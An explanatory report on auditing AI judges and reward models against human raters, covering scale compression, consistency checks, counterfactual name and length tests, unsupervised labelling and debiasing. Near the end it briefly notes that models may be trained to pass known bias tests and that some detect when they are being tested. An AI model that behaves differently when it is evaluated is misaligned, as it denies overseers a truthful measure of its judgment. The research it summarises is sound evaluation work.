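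### Do AI raters avoid the ends of the scale?

GPT-4o tends not to give top marks. This resembles central tendency, the habit of avoiding the ends of a scale, which psychologists have long observed in human raters. Central tendency is separate from severity, which means scoring low overall. In *Evaluating the consistency between human raters and three AI systems*, three chatbots scored 92 essays by Korean ninth-graders higher than people did, but their scores were less spread out.

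Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found central tendency in a medical task. Doctors sometimes screen for cognitive impairment by asking a patient to draw a clock, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 to 5. The researchers chose 597 drawings with almost equal numbers at each score and had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score them. The models gave too few 0s and 5s, often choosing 1 and 4 instead.

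The problem didn't show up in overall accuracy. GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, and the best image model trained on human scores did so on 91%. But the image model's scores, unlike GPT-5's, were spread out much like the human ones. Showing GPT-5 five example drawings for each score, 30 in all, didn't remove the effect, and neither did taking the medical terms out of the instructions.

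Part of such a pattern can be an illusion. An essay with a very low human score has probably been unlucky with its rater, so even a perfect model would tend to score it higher. The reverse is true of essays with very high scores. Sunkavalli's models averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays and 216 below it for the strongest fifth, but this comparison exaggerates the pattern.

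Sunkavalli therefore repeated the test on four sets of English essays that two trained people had scored independently. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by quality using one person's scores and compared the models' scores with the other's, so that luck in the first score wouldn't affect the result. All 11 models still compressed the scale in two sets. The effect was absent in the third set and reversed in the fourth, which consisted of long narratives.

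When AI raters do compress the scale, weak writers gain and strong writers lose, so adding the same number of points to every score can't correct it. A group with many strong writers can lose out even if the model responds only to quality. Comparing human and AI scores also can't show whether the model compresses the scale or human raters exaggerate differences. Written definitions of the scores can help. In the clock test, a 0 means the drawing isn't recognisable as a clock, so the lowest score has a meaning that doesn't depend on how often raters give it.

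Another classic rater effect is halo, in which a rater's overall impression of an essay affects its scores on separate criteria, such as grammar and argument. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that AI models showed at least as much halo as trained people, but the models and the people had scored different essays on different criteria. When both scored the same essays on the same criteria, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

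## What can consistency checks show?

Suppose a rater prefers essay A to essay B when A comes first, but prefers B when B comes first. If one essay is better, one of those judgments must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing which essay is better. A consistency check looks for contradictions like this among a judge's answers to related questions. It doesn't require gold labels or the anchor that exam-fairness methods rely on. However, it can't detect a judge's errors if they are consistent with each other.

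### Coherence and correspondence

Psychologists distinguish coherence, which is whether judgments are consistent with each other, from correspondence, which is whether they match the world. The main statement of this distinction is in Kenneth Hammond's 1996 book *Human Judgment and Social Policy*, quoted at length in *Introduction to the special issue* (Dunwoody, 2009). Hammond wrote that correspondence researchers study how accurate people's judgments are, however people reach them, while coherence researchers test for internal consistency, "irrespective of whether the judgment is empirically accurate". A forecaster who always gives a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of no rain is coherent, but if it rains on one day in ten, her forecasts correspond poorly to the weather.

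Hammond argued that people tend to look irrational in studies of coherence and well adapted in studies of correspondence. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*, points out that both terms have since changed in meaning, so studies that use them don't always measure the same thing.

A consistency check could replace an answer key if coherent people were always accurate. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that most earlier studies found only a weak connection between coherence and accuracy. Its own study found that "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants in a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments, did at least as well on tests of coherence as less accurate forecasters and undergraduates. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall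 and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger experiment on poker, in which more coherent people also judged probabilities more accurately. Coherence is therefore some evidence of general accuracy, but these studies don't show that a coherent judge is free of any particular bias.

### How a contradiction proves an error

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wanted to test models on tasks where people can't supply the right answers. Each of their checks has the form

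if P holds between the questions, then Q must hold between the right answers

A consistency check needs a fact P that people can verify and a condition Q on the model's answers that follows from P. If the answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, although the check doesn't show which. In the essay example, P is that the two questions differ only in the order of the essays, and Q is that the same essay wins both times. Counterfactual pairs are another example.

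The first test was on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns doesn't affect who should win if castling is impossible. But in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of the original and transformed boards differed by more than 0.05, and in 0.6% they differed by more than 0.25. In one position from a real game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, which fell to 0% once Black played the move it recommended.

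Large contradictions were rare, and a random sample could easily have missed them. When Fluri and colleagues searched for positions likely to cause failures, they found up to nine times as many of them. Passing a few hundred random checks is therefore weak evidence that a model is consistent.

They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events. The table gives the share of tests with a strong violation, meaning one that scores above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

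| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals never move backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Telling GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut failures of the first rule to 2.9%. But failures on reworded questions rose to 17.3%, so improving a model on one check doesn't necessarily make it more consistent overall.

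The legal tests are closer to the judgments that raters make. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and Fluri and colleagues then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. We can tell this is a mistake without knowing which suspects should get bail. But the researchers left the suspects' demographic details unchanged, so a model that refused bail to every suspect of one race would have passed the test for all of those suspects.

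### Does making a model more consistent make it more accurate?

Forecasting is a good place to study this question because researchers can eventually check forecasts against what happened. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran ten checks on a range of models and compared the results with the models' Brier scores. One check tests whether

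P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B)

Across models, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from forecasting websites, and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the rule about an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so models that broke that rule more were, if anything, more accurate on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues add that the overall relationship exists partly because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

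They also tried to improve GPT-4o mini by adjusting its forecasts on related questions to make them consistent. This made it more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy. They point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several checks. It would fail the check above, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%, so a varied set of checks is harder to pass without understanding the questions.

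Newer models still contradict themselves. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with access to news search. When it answered related questions separately, it often gave probabilities that couldn't all be right. But *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested events consistently, so results depend on the test.

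Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing the GPT-5.1 forecasts. Two removed every violation the researchers tested for. One of these moved the forecasts to the nearest consistent set and reduced the Brier score by 2.8%. The other used a language model without further training and increased the score by 4.0%. Their own method, which trained a model to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts, left some contradictions but reduced the score by 9.3%. Without access to the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, which suggests that most of the gain came from using the evidence better.

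An auditor should also ask whether developers trained the model to pass consistency checks. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites several studies in which training made models' probabilities more coherent. If developers optimise a model for a particular check, passing it is weaker evidence about the model's judgment on anything else.

### Running the same check on a model and its raters

Five checks suit judges of essays or chatbot answers.

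| Check | What a consistent judge does |
|---|---|
| Swapped order | Prefers the same essay whichever comes first |
| Negation | Never calls the same essay both the better and the worse of a pair |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to C after preferring A to B and B to C |
| Repeated scoring | Gives an essay the same score next week |
| Parts against whole | Fails an essay that lacks something the rules call essential |

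A model's failures alone can't show whether it is better or worse than its raters, so the raters have to take the same test. In the invented example below, a model compares 100 pairs of essays in both orders. The raters divide the same pairs among themselves, and the same rater judges a pair in both orders, some weeks apart. One essay in each pair is really better.

| | Raters | Model |
|---|---|---|
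| Same essay won in both orders | 70 pairs | 96 pairs |
| First essay won both times | 24 pairs | 2 pairs |
| Second essay won both times | 6 pairs | 2 pairs |
| Share of all choices that went to the first essay | 59% | 50% |
| Lowest possible error rate | 15% | 2% |
| Highest possible error rate | 85% | 98% |

Each essay comes first exactly once, so a judge whose choices don't depend on position should choose the first essay half the time. The raters chose it 59% of the time and the model 50%. This supports the claim that the model has less overall bias towards the first essay than its raters do, and the test doesn't require knowing which essays were better.

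The error rates are much less informative. When a judge contradicts itself about a pair, exactly one of its two answers is wrong. The raters did this on 30 pairs, so at least 30 of their 200 answers (15%) were wrong. When a judge is consistent about a pair, both answers are right or both are wrong. The model's greater consistency therefore lowers its minimum error rate but raises its maximum. It could be an excellent judge or be choosing the longer essay almost every time. Swapping the order doesn't change which essay is longer, so this check can't detect a preference for length.

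Failing a check proves that a judge has made an error, but a judge can pass by applying the same prejudice every time. A rule that always chooses the longer essay would pass the first four checks in the list, while thoughtful raters who sometimes change their minds would fail them.

Some models also pass certain checks by design. A Bradley–Terry reward model, for instance, can't fail the transitivity check, whereas a panel of raters can fail it even if every member passes. If Ann ranks three essays A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cleo ranks them C, A, B, the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A fair test therefore has to specify whether the model is being compared with individual raters or with their majority vote.

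Scoring the same cases twice favours machines in a similar way. Mellers and colleagues describe a study in which 27 doctors estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 cases, five of which appeared twice. Their two estimates differed by more than 10 percentage points in 38% of the repeated cases, and by more than 20 points in 13%. A formula would pass this check because it gives the same estimate both times, even if it overestimated every patient's risk by 30 points.

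### When a verdict doesn't match its parts

Comparing parts with the whole can reveal a bias in the raters' labels. Many datasets for testing AI-written summaries define a summary as faithful only if the source document supports every sentence, but most of them record just one human verdict for the whole summary. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, August 2026) tests whether those verdicts follow that rule.

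Five AI judges labeled each sentence 1 if the source supported it and 0 if it didn't. The labels were combined in two ways. The minimum follows the strict rule, so one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence gets 0.67. If people applied the strict rule, their verdicts should correlate more closely with the minimum than with the mean.

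In two of the four datasets, the verdicts correlated more closely with the mean than with the minimum for all five judges. In the largest, which had 20,000 examples, the correlations for the biggest AI judge were 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. In the other two datasets, the mean had the higher correlation for three of the five judges. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people tend to call a summary faithful if most of it is.

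This argument depends on the AI judges being fairly accurate, because a single false alarm makes the minimum 0. A judge that gets 10% of sentences wrong would raise at least one false alarm in 57% of flawless eight-sentence summaries. Zhang and colleagues prove that the verdicts of people who follow the strict rule must correlate more closely with the minimum if the AI judge's error rate is below some threshold. The proof also assumes that the judge's errors on different sentences are independent, and that the judge is as likely to reject a supported sentence as to accept an unsupported one.

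An error rate below 17.5% was low enough for one dataset, below 32.2% for another, and below 50% for the others. The researchers labelled a sample of sentences by hand and found that every judge met the standard. However, one dataset contributed only 28 usable sentences because the software that split its summaries left many fragments. It is also doubtful that a judge's errors are independent, since a judge that misunderstands a document could easily get several sentences about it wrong.

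A manual check by Zhang and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They reviewed 78 sentences that all five AI judges had rejected, taken from summaries that human raters had called faithful. They agreed with the judges on 61 of them, so the raters had missed real errors.

Averaging is only one possible reason. The proof assumes that a person's verdict depends only on how many sentences are supported. Someone who tries to follow the strict rule but overlooks some errors would also accept a summary with one bad sentence more often than a summary with five. And some datasets contain yes-or-no labels converted from other kinds of ratings, so the original raters may not have been applying the strict rule.

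Whatever the reason, a model that applied the strict rule correctly would lose marks against these labels. The parts can therefore give an auditor reason to question the labels instead of the model. To show that an AI judge is less prone to this bias than people, the auditor would also have to ask it for a single verdict on each summary and compare it with the sentences in the same way.

### Labelling by coherence alone

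Some researchers use consistency to produce labels as well as to test them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in which a pretrained model labels a set of examples without seeing any human labels. The method searches for the labels with the highest value of

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

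Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to the labels. The weight α sets how much this sum counts relative to contradictions, such as labeling A better than B and also B better than A.

ICM typically starts with eight randomly labeled examples. At each step, it picks an example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels. If this creates a contradiction, ICM changes the conflicting labels to the consistent combination with the highest score. It keeps the new labels if the total score has risen. Otherwise it usually restores the old ones, and it does so more often as the search continues. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

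| Task | Comparison labels | Accuracy after training on comparison labels | Accuracy after training on ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | Gold | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | Gold | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | One person per example | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | Gold | 80.5% | 79.7% |

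On chatbot answers, the model trained with ICM beat the one trained on human labels. But the answer key for this task was the majority vote of four people, while the human training labels came from one person per example. ICM may therefore have avoided only the noise of individual raters, not a bias the raters shared.

The blog task gives better evidence that the model outperformed people, because the answer key came from the bloggers' own reports of their gender. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time, well below the model's 80%. Their labels were also perfectly consistent, so a check for contradictions would have missed their errors. Higher accuracy still doesn't rule out bias, because a model could do well by relying on stereotypes about what men and women write about, while misclassifying most of the people who don't fit them.

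ICM can find only concepts that the pretrained model already associates with the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Because of this limit, a rater's odd personal taste could be kept out of the labels, but ICM can also miss a legitimate standard the model didn't learn in pretraining.

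In another experiment, training on ICM's labels produced a better model than training on labels with the same number of random mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes may follow the model's existing misconceptions, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't remove those misconceptions.

### Other features that fit the same rules

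An earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on logical consistency alone. It trains a probe, a simple formula applied to a language model's internal activity, to give opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The probe is meant to pick out what the model represents as true.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, a 2023 critique by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, argues that many prominent features besides truth satisfy such rules. For example, a probe could answer "true" to "this essay is good" and "false" to "this essay is not good" whenever the essay is long, and reverse both answers when it is short. It would never contradict itself, but it would be detecting length instead of quality. The rules also treat true and false symmetrically, so they can't show which of the probe's two answers means "true". When Wen and colleagues tested CCS, they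 tried both interpretations and reported the more accurate one. CCS still scored only 53% on chatbot answers, 63% on misconceptions and 67% on maths solutions.

ICM did better on all three tasks. Wen and colleagues attribute this to mutual predictability, which is higher when labels reflect a single concept the model understands. That concept can still be a prejudice. If a model has learned from people's writing to associate length with quality, labels that always rank the longer essay higher will be easy to predict from one another and will contain no contradictions, so ICM could give them a high score.

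## What can changing one irrelevant detail show?

Consistency checks can miss a steady preference for long essays. An auditor can detect it by varying an essay's length and checking whether its score changes. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. If the model and its raters judge the same pairs, the auditor can compare how strongly length influences each.

### How the right answer cancels out

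Suppose a judge scores an essay under a common English name and again under a foreign one. Each score is a sum:

score = right answer + effect of the name + other biases + noise

The essay deserves the same score whoever wrote it, so subtracting one score from the other removes the right answer. Biases towards other features, such as length, usually cancel too, because both versions have those features. Averaging over many essays removes most of the noise, which leaves

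effect of the foreign name = average of (score under the foreign name − score under the English name)

A model can score each version in a separate session, with no memory of the other, but a human rater who recognises an essay may repeat the earlier score, or guess the purpose of the test and try to look fair. Auditors can avoid this by randomly assigning the two versions to different raters. Differences in the raters' severity then add noise to each comparison, but they favour neither name on average.

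### Testing the difference

Suppose the foreign name lowers an essay's score by 0.30 points with the raters and 0.10 points with the model. The model's bias then appears to be 0.20 points smaller. To check whether chance could explain this difference, the auditor subtracts the model's penalty from the raters' penalty on each essay. If the differences across 400 essays average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 1.5/√400 = 0.075, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.35. With only 100 essays, the interval would run from −0.09 to 0.49, so the model might be no less biased than the raters.

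These intervals treat the essays as independent. If the same ten raters scored all of them, two or three very prejudiced people could account for the whole effect. To draw conclusions about raters in general, an auditor has to allow for variation among raters as well as among essays.

Showing that the model is less biased than the raters requires testing the difference between their penalties, not just finding a statistically significant penalty among the raters and none in the model. If the raters' penalty is 0.30 ± 0.25 and the model's is 0.10 ± 0.16, only the raters' is clearly above zero. But if the two errors are independent, the difference is 0.20 ± 0.30, which could easily be zero.

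The auditor should also compare the sizes of the two biases, ignoring their direction. If the raters penalized foreign names by 0.30 points and the model gave them a bonus of 0.10, the two effects would differ by 0.40 points, but the model's bias would be only 0.20 points smaller.

### Putting both judges on one scale

A penalty of only 0.10 points doesn't show that the model is fairer than its raters if it hardly uses the scale. A model that gave every essay a 3 would show no effect from changing the name, and one that shrank all differences to a third of their size would reduce the raters' 0.30-point penalty to 0.10 without being any fairer. This can happen in practice, since some AI raters avoid the ends of the scale, as GPT-4o did with school essays.

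One remedy is to measure each judge's penalty relative to how much that judge rewards a real improvement in quality. The auditor makes a second change that clearly improves the essays, such as correcting their factual errors, and records how much each judge's scores rise.

| | Raters | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for the foreign name | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reward for correcting the facts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
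| Penalty as a share of the reward | 30% | 10% | 40% |

Both models take off the same number of points for a foreign name, but Model A is less biased than the raters and Model B is more biased. With Model B, a foreign name cancels 40% of the benefit of getting the facts right. The percentage could be different for other kinds of improvement, so the auditor should try several.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, estimate the scale and the effects of several features together. Leaving out the cut-offs that turn hidden scores into ratings, their model is

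AI judge's hidden score = β × people's hidden score + γ × feature

The number β measures how far the AI judge's score moves when the human score moves by one point, and γ measures how much extra weight the AI judge gives to the feature. To estimate them, the researchers get the probability of each rating the AI judge could give, directly or by sampling its answer many times. They convert these probabilities into a hidden score, then fit the human ratings to that score and to features such as length. The method gives a confidence interval for each γ, so an auditor can test whether the AI judge and people treat a feature differently.

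If the scores in the table were hidden scores, Model A would have a β of 1 and a γ of +0.20, the difference between the raters' −0.30 and its own −0.10. The method measures bias relative to people's preferences, so γ would also be +0.20 if the raters ignored names and the model gave foreign ones a 0.20 bonus. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that a gap between model and human judgments may come from human bias. They recommend correcting relative to human preferences when the goal is to match people, and their corrections brought six AI judges closer to human ratings. To find out whether a model is less biased than people, an auditor also needs to know how the raters themselves respond to the changed name, which counterfactual pairs show.

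### When human preference is the ideal

Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to users' questions to make 100 counterfactual pairs for each of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness). Their reward models favoured jargon more than people did.

When GPT-4o rewrites an answer to change one feature, it may change other things too. For example, it might smooth the grammar, and a judge could reward that. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first adding the feature and then removing it from the new version. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. If both rewrites smooth the grammar equally, the effect cancels out.

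This can't correct a rewrite that changes the substance of an answer. In one example from the paper, the short answer states that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds that the exercise could be jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day. A reader might prefer the long version because of this added advice rather than its length.

Three people judged each pair. Paid participants from the US and UK judged the pairs for four of the features, but three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because those questions required knowledge of language technology. Their judgments are weaker evidence because they knew what the study was about.

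Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this disagreement "miscalibration" and say the ideal model would never disagree with the majority, so by their definition a model that is less biased than people is miscalibrated.

To retrain the reward models, the researchers took pairs from the training data in which neither answer had the feature, added the feature to the answer people had rejected, and kept the other answer as the winner. Training on these examples reduced the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. The table shows how often people and models chose the version with more of a feature when the researchers retrained the models on one feature at a time.

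| Feature | People | Models before | Models after |
|---|---|---|---|
| List formatting | about 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Length | 34% | 60% | 45% |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% | 22% |

If a feature is irrelevant, a fair judge should choose the version with it about half the time. Retraining moved the models' preference for lists towards that 50%. But people still strongly preferred lists, so the models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, which the study reports as a slight loss. The rise is within the margin of error, but one would expect disagreement to rise when a model becomes less biased than its raters.

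The opposite happened with jargon. The models were almost indifferent to it before retraining, but afterwards they avoided it as strongly as people did. Disagreement fell by 17 percentage points, the second-largest improvement in the study, after vagueness. But if jargon doesn't matter, retraining gave the models a new bias.

Most people would say that needless jargon makes an answer worse. Whether the models or people are closer to a fair judge then depends on how often that judge would choose the version with jargon. People chose it 21% of the time and the original models 48%, so the models are closer only if the judge's rate is above the halfway point of 34%. For length, the halfway point is 47%. A specific answer to a scientific question should beat a vague one, so vagueness was never meant to be an irrelevant detail. The models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, which looks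 like an error by any standard.

The human votes were also noisy. The study scores agreement as 100% when all three people agree and 67% when they split two to one, so three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. Actual agreement was 72% for length and 74% for flattery, so the majority vote on any one of those pairs means very little, and even a good model would often disagree with it. Overall preferences are more informative because they combine about 100 pairs. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while three general-purpose models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs. If flattery is irrelevant, those models were clearly more biased than people.

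### Did people take the same test?

Researchers have compared people and models as judges since at least 2024, when Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues published *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, but the models of that time are now several generations old. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI judges on 4,500 answers from nine benchmarks. The judges scored each answer from 1 to 10, with and without changes such as a note about its author or a claim that earlier reviewers disliked it.

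Six computer science graduate students rated the pairs in which a language model had changed the length or tone, and three rated the pairs with added notes or citation marks. They saw both versions and rated the changed one from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning equally good. The table compares their ratings of overall quality with the scores from Llama-3.1-8B, the AI judge that Xu and colleagues studied most closely.

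| What the added text is about | Change in the AI judge's score when it is unfavourable | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviewers' opinions | −1.56 | 2.97 |
| The author's identity, such as "a known extremist" | −0.94 | 2.98 |
| Missing citations | −0.79 | 2.96 |
| Whether anyone has checked the answer | −0.57 | 2.99 |

Statistical tests showed that people's average ratings were within 0.30 points of "equally good" for every kind of change. Xu and colleagues conclude that the AI judges overreacted to the notes. Larger models did better, but even GPT-4.1 took off an average of 0.36 points for the unfavourable changes.

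However, the students and the AI judges did different tasks. The students compared the two versions directly, so they could see that the answer hadn't changed, while the AI judges scored each version alone. A student who saw only the version by "a known extremist" might also have marked it down. And if the students' pairs included both favourable and unfavourable notes, opposite reactions could have cancelled out.

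The students' ratings are more useful as evidence that the notes are irrelevant by the standard people endorse when they can see exactly what changed. The AI judges did not meet that standard. Testing whether the models are more biased than people would require human raters who each see only one version and use the same 10-point scale.

Some of the notes may also be relevant. If 87% of earlier reviewers found an answer unhelpful, a judge who can't check the answer has some reason to lower its score. Xu and colleagues ran their human evaluation partly to address this objection. But the students had to rate the quality of the text, whereas someone estimating how likely the answer is to be right could reasonably use the reviewers' opinions.

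### A model and federal judges

A legal experiment comes closer to a fair comparison. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

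This design changes one detail that the law treats as irrelevant, sympathy, and one that it treats as important, precedent. Changing the precedent, like the factual corrections in the essay example, shows whether a judge who ignores sympathy is responding to anything at all. GPT-4o and law students who took part in the same experiment were strongly affected by precedent and not by sympathy. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o to behave more like the judges, without success.

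By the formal standard, GPT-4o was less biased by sympathy than experienced professionals, but the evidence is limited. If the 31 judges were spread evenly, only about eight saw each version. There was also only one case, and running a model on it many times gives a precise estimate for that case but no information about other cases.

A follow-up paper used a different dispute and more judges. Lawtee's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a blog post on the paper, describes a passenger injured in a road accident while getting a lift from a friend. The researchers varied the type of legal rule, how much sympathy the parties deserved and where the accident happened, then compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. GPT-5 applied the law correctly every time. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of an April 2026 lecture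 by Eric Posner, reports that the human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made factual or legal errors.

Posner doesn't conclude that the models are better judges. He pointed out in the lecture that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" In his view, experienced judges draw on fairness and social context that published opinions leave out, and models learn mainly from those opinions. University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes a Washington Post column that calls the judges' behaviour a sign of either "manifest fallibility" or "superior wisdom".

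The experiment can't settle that dispute, because it only measures the difference between the weight GPT-4o gives sympathy and the weight the judges give it. GPT-4o is less biased than the judges if sympathy deserves no weight, but it is biased against sympathetic defendants if sympathy deserves as much weight as the judges gave it. Likewise, suppose a seemingly irrelevant flaw lowers an essay's score by 0.30 points with the raters and 0.10 with the model. The model is closer to the right penalty if that penalty is below 0.20, and the raters are closer if it is above. Almost everyone would put the right penalty for a foreign name at zero, so it is safe to conclude that the model is less biased there. That conclusion isn't safe for a few missing articles, because people may disagree about the right penalty.

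### Changing the name on a résumé

Names are therefore a good subject for these tests, and researchers have used them most in hiring. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarises an experiment in which An and colleagues had five language models score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. They randomly assigned each candidate's education, experience and skills, and chose names that signalled a gender and a race.

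The résumés weren't matched pairs, but there were so many of them that random assignment gave each group of names nearly the same mix of qualifications. Differences in quality therefore still cancel when group averages are compared. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with white men as the baseline, were as follows.

| Name suggests | Difference in score | Change in the chance of scoring at least 80 |
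|---|---|---|
| Black woman | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White woman | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black man | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

All five models favoured women, and most of them scored Black men below white men. The last column uses a scale that applies to both people and models. If employers interview everyone who scores at least 80, about 14 in every 1,000 Black men would lose an interview because of their names, even though few employers care about a difference of 0.30 points out of 100.

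The summary mentions no human recruiters who scored the same résumés. It compares the models with earlier research on employers and concludes that the pattern "differs markedly" from typical human bias. But the earlier studies used different résumés and jobs, at different times, so they can't show whether these models are more or less biased than the people they would replace. Showing that would require recruiters to screen a random sample of the same résumés, so the auditor could compare how many interviews each group lost.

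A name may suggest someone's age, social class or religion as well as their race and gender, and a model could be reacting to any of these. Using many different names for each group helps, but not if they all suggest the same age, class or religion.

### Effects that cancel or go untested

Averages can also hide a bias in the hiring results. If the four groups were equally large, Black candidates would score only 0.07 points lower than white candidates on average, because the bonus for Black women would almost cancel the penalty for Black men. An auditor who tested race alone could conclude that race hardly affects the model's scores.

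Averaging also hid opposite effects among the favourable changes in Xu and colleagues' study. Adding a claim that experts had carefully revised an answer raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score by 0.77 points, while adding a claim that most reviewers liked it lowered the score by 0.46. The average effect of all seven favourable changes was only +0.07. The size of an effect can also depend on the type of question. Identifying the author with a disliked group lowered the score by 0.55 points on maths problems and by 2.03 on questions designed to reveal social prejudice.

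Breaking results down by group and type of item reveals such patterns if the auditor knows which groups to look at. If not, the spread of the differences can help. When the noise in the two scores is independent,

variance of the differences = variance of the detail's real effect + 2 × noise variance

The auditor estimates the noise by having the judge score identical versions more than once. Suppose changing the name has no effect on average, the score differences between paired versions have a variance of 1, and the noise in each score has a variance of 0.3. Each difference involves two scores, so noise accounts for 0.6 of its variance. The remaining 0.4 is the variance of the real effect, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the name substantially raises some essays' scores and lowers others'. A model could have a smaller average effect than its raters and still treat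 more individual writers unfairly.

Biases that nobody thought to test are a harder problem. A model could be less biased than its raters about names, length and jargon, but more biased about essays that mention religion or use British spelling. As with consistency checks, developers may have trained the model to pass the best-known tests. Training can also replace one bias with another, and some models detect when they are being tested.

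Looking for features that predict where the model and its raters disagree can suggest new tests. Maia Polo and colleagues' method allows this because its features can be patterns that a neural network has found in the text instead of properties a researcher has named. But the search would miss a feature that sways the model and the raters equally, because its γ is zero. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' data, people and reward models shared a strong preference for lists, which would be very hard to find this way. The researchers noticed it because they had already decided to test lists.

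## What does a successful debiasing result prove?

When developers find that a model favours long essays or certain names, they usually try to remove the bias and report how far a bias score fell. A lower score can mislead, as it did with the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained to avoid jargon. To interpret the drop, an auditor needs to know what the method assumed unbiased labels would be, and whether the score would have fallen even if the bias had remained.

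### Four ways to decide what the right label was

One approach keeps the raters' labels but gives some of them more weight. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the right labels satisfy a fairness rule, such as equal shares of qualified people in every group. They also assume that the raters' labels are as close to the right ones as their bias allows. Under that rule, it follows that for everyone in a group

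unbiased odds of "qualified" = raters' odds of "qualified" × a constant

In the earlier example, raters labelled 200 applicants from group B "qualified" and 300 "unqualified", and they labelled half of group A "qualified". If each "qualified" label in B counts 1.5 times as much as each "unqualified" one, B's weighted labels split evenly too. Jiang and Nachum find suitable weights by training a model, comparing how often it accepts each group, adjusting the weights and retraining.

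If the groups really are equally qualified, this moves the model in the right direction. If only 200 people in B are qualified, it creates a bias towards B, and the fairness score is just as good. The constant also can't help every applicant the raters treated unfairly. It raises the acceptance rate of an applicant they would accept 40% of the time to 50%, but an applicant they would never accept stays at zero.

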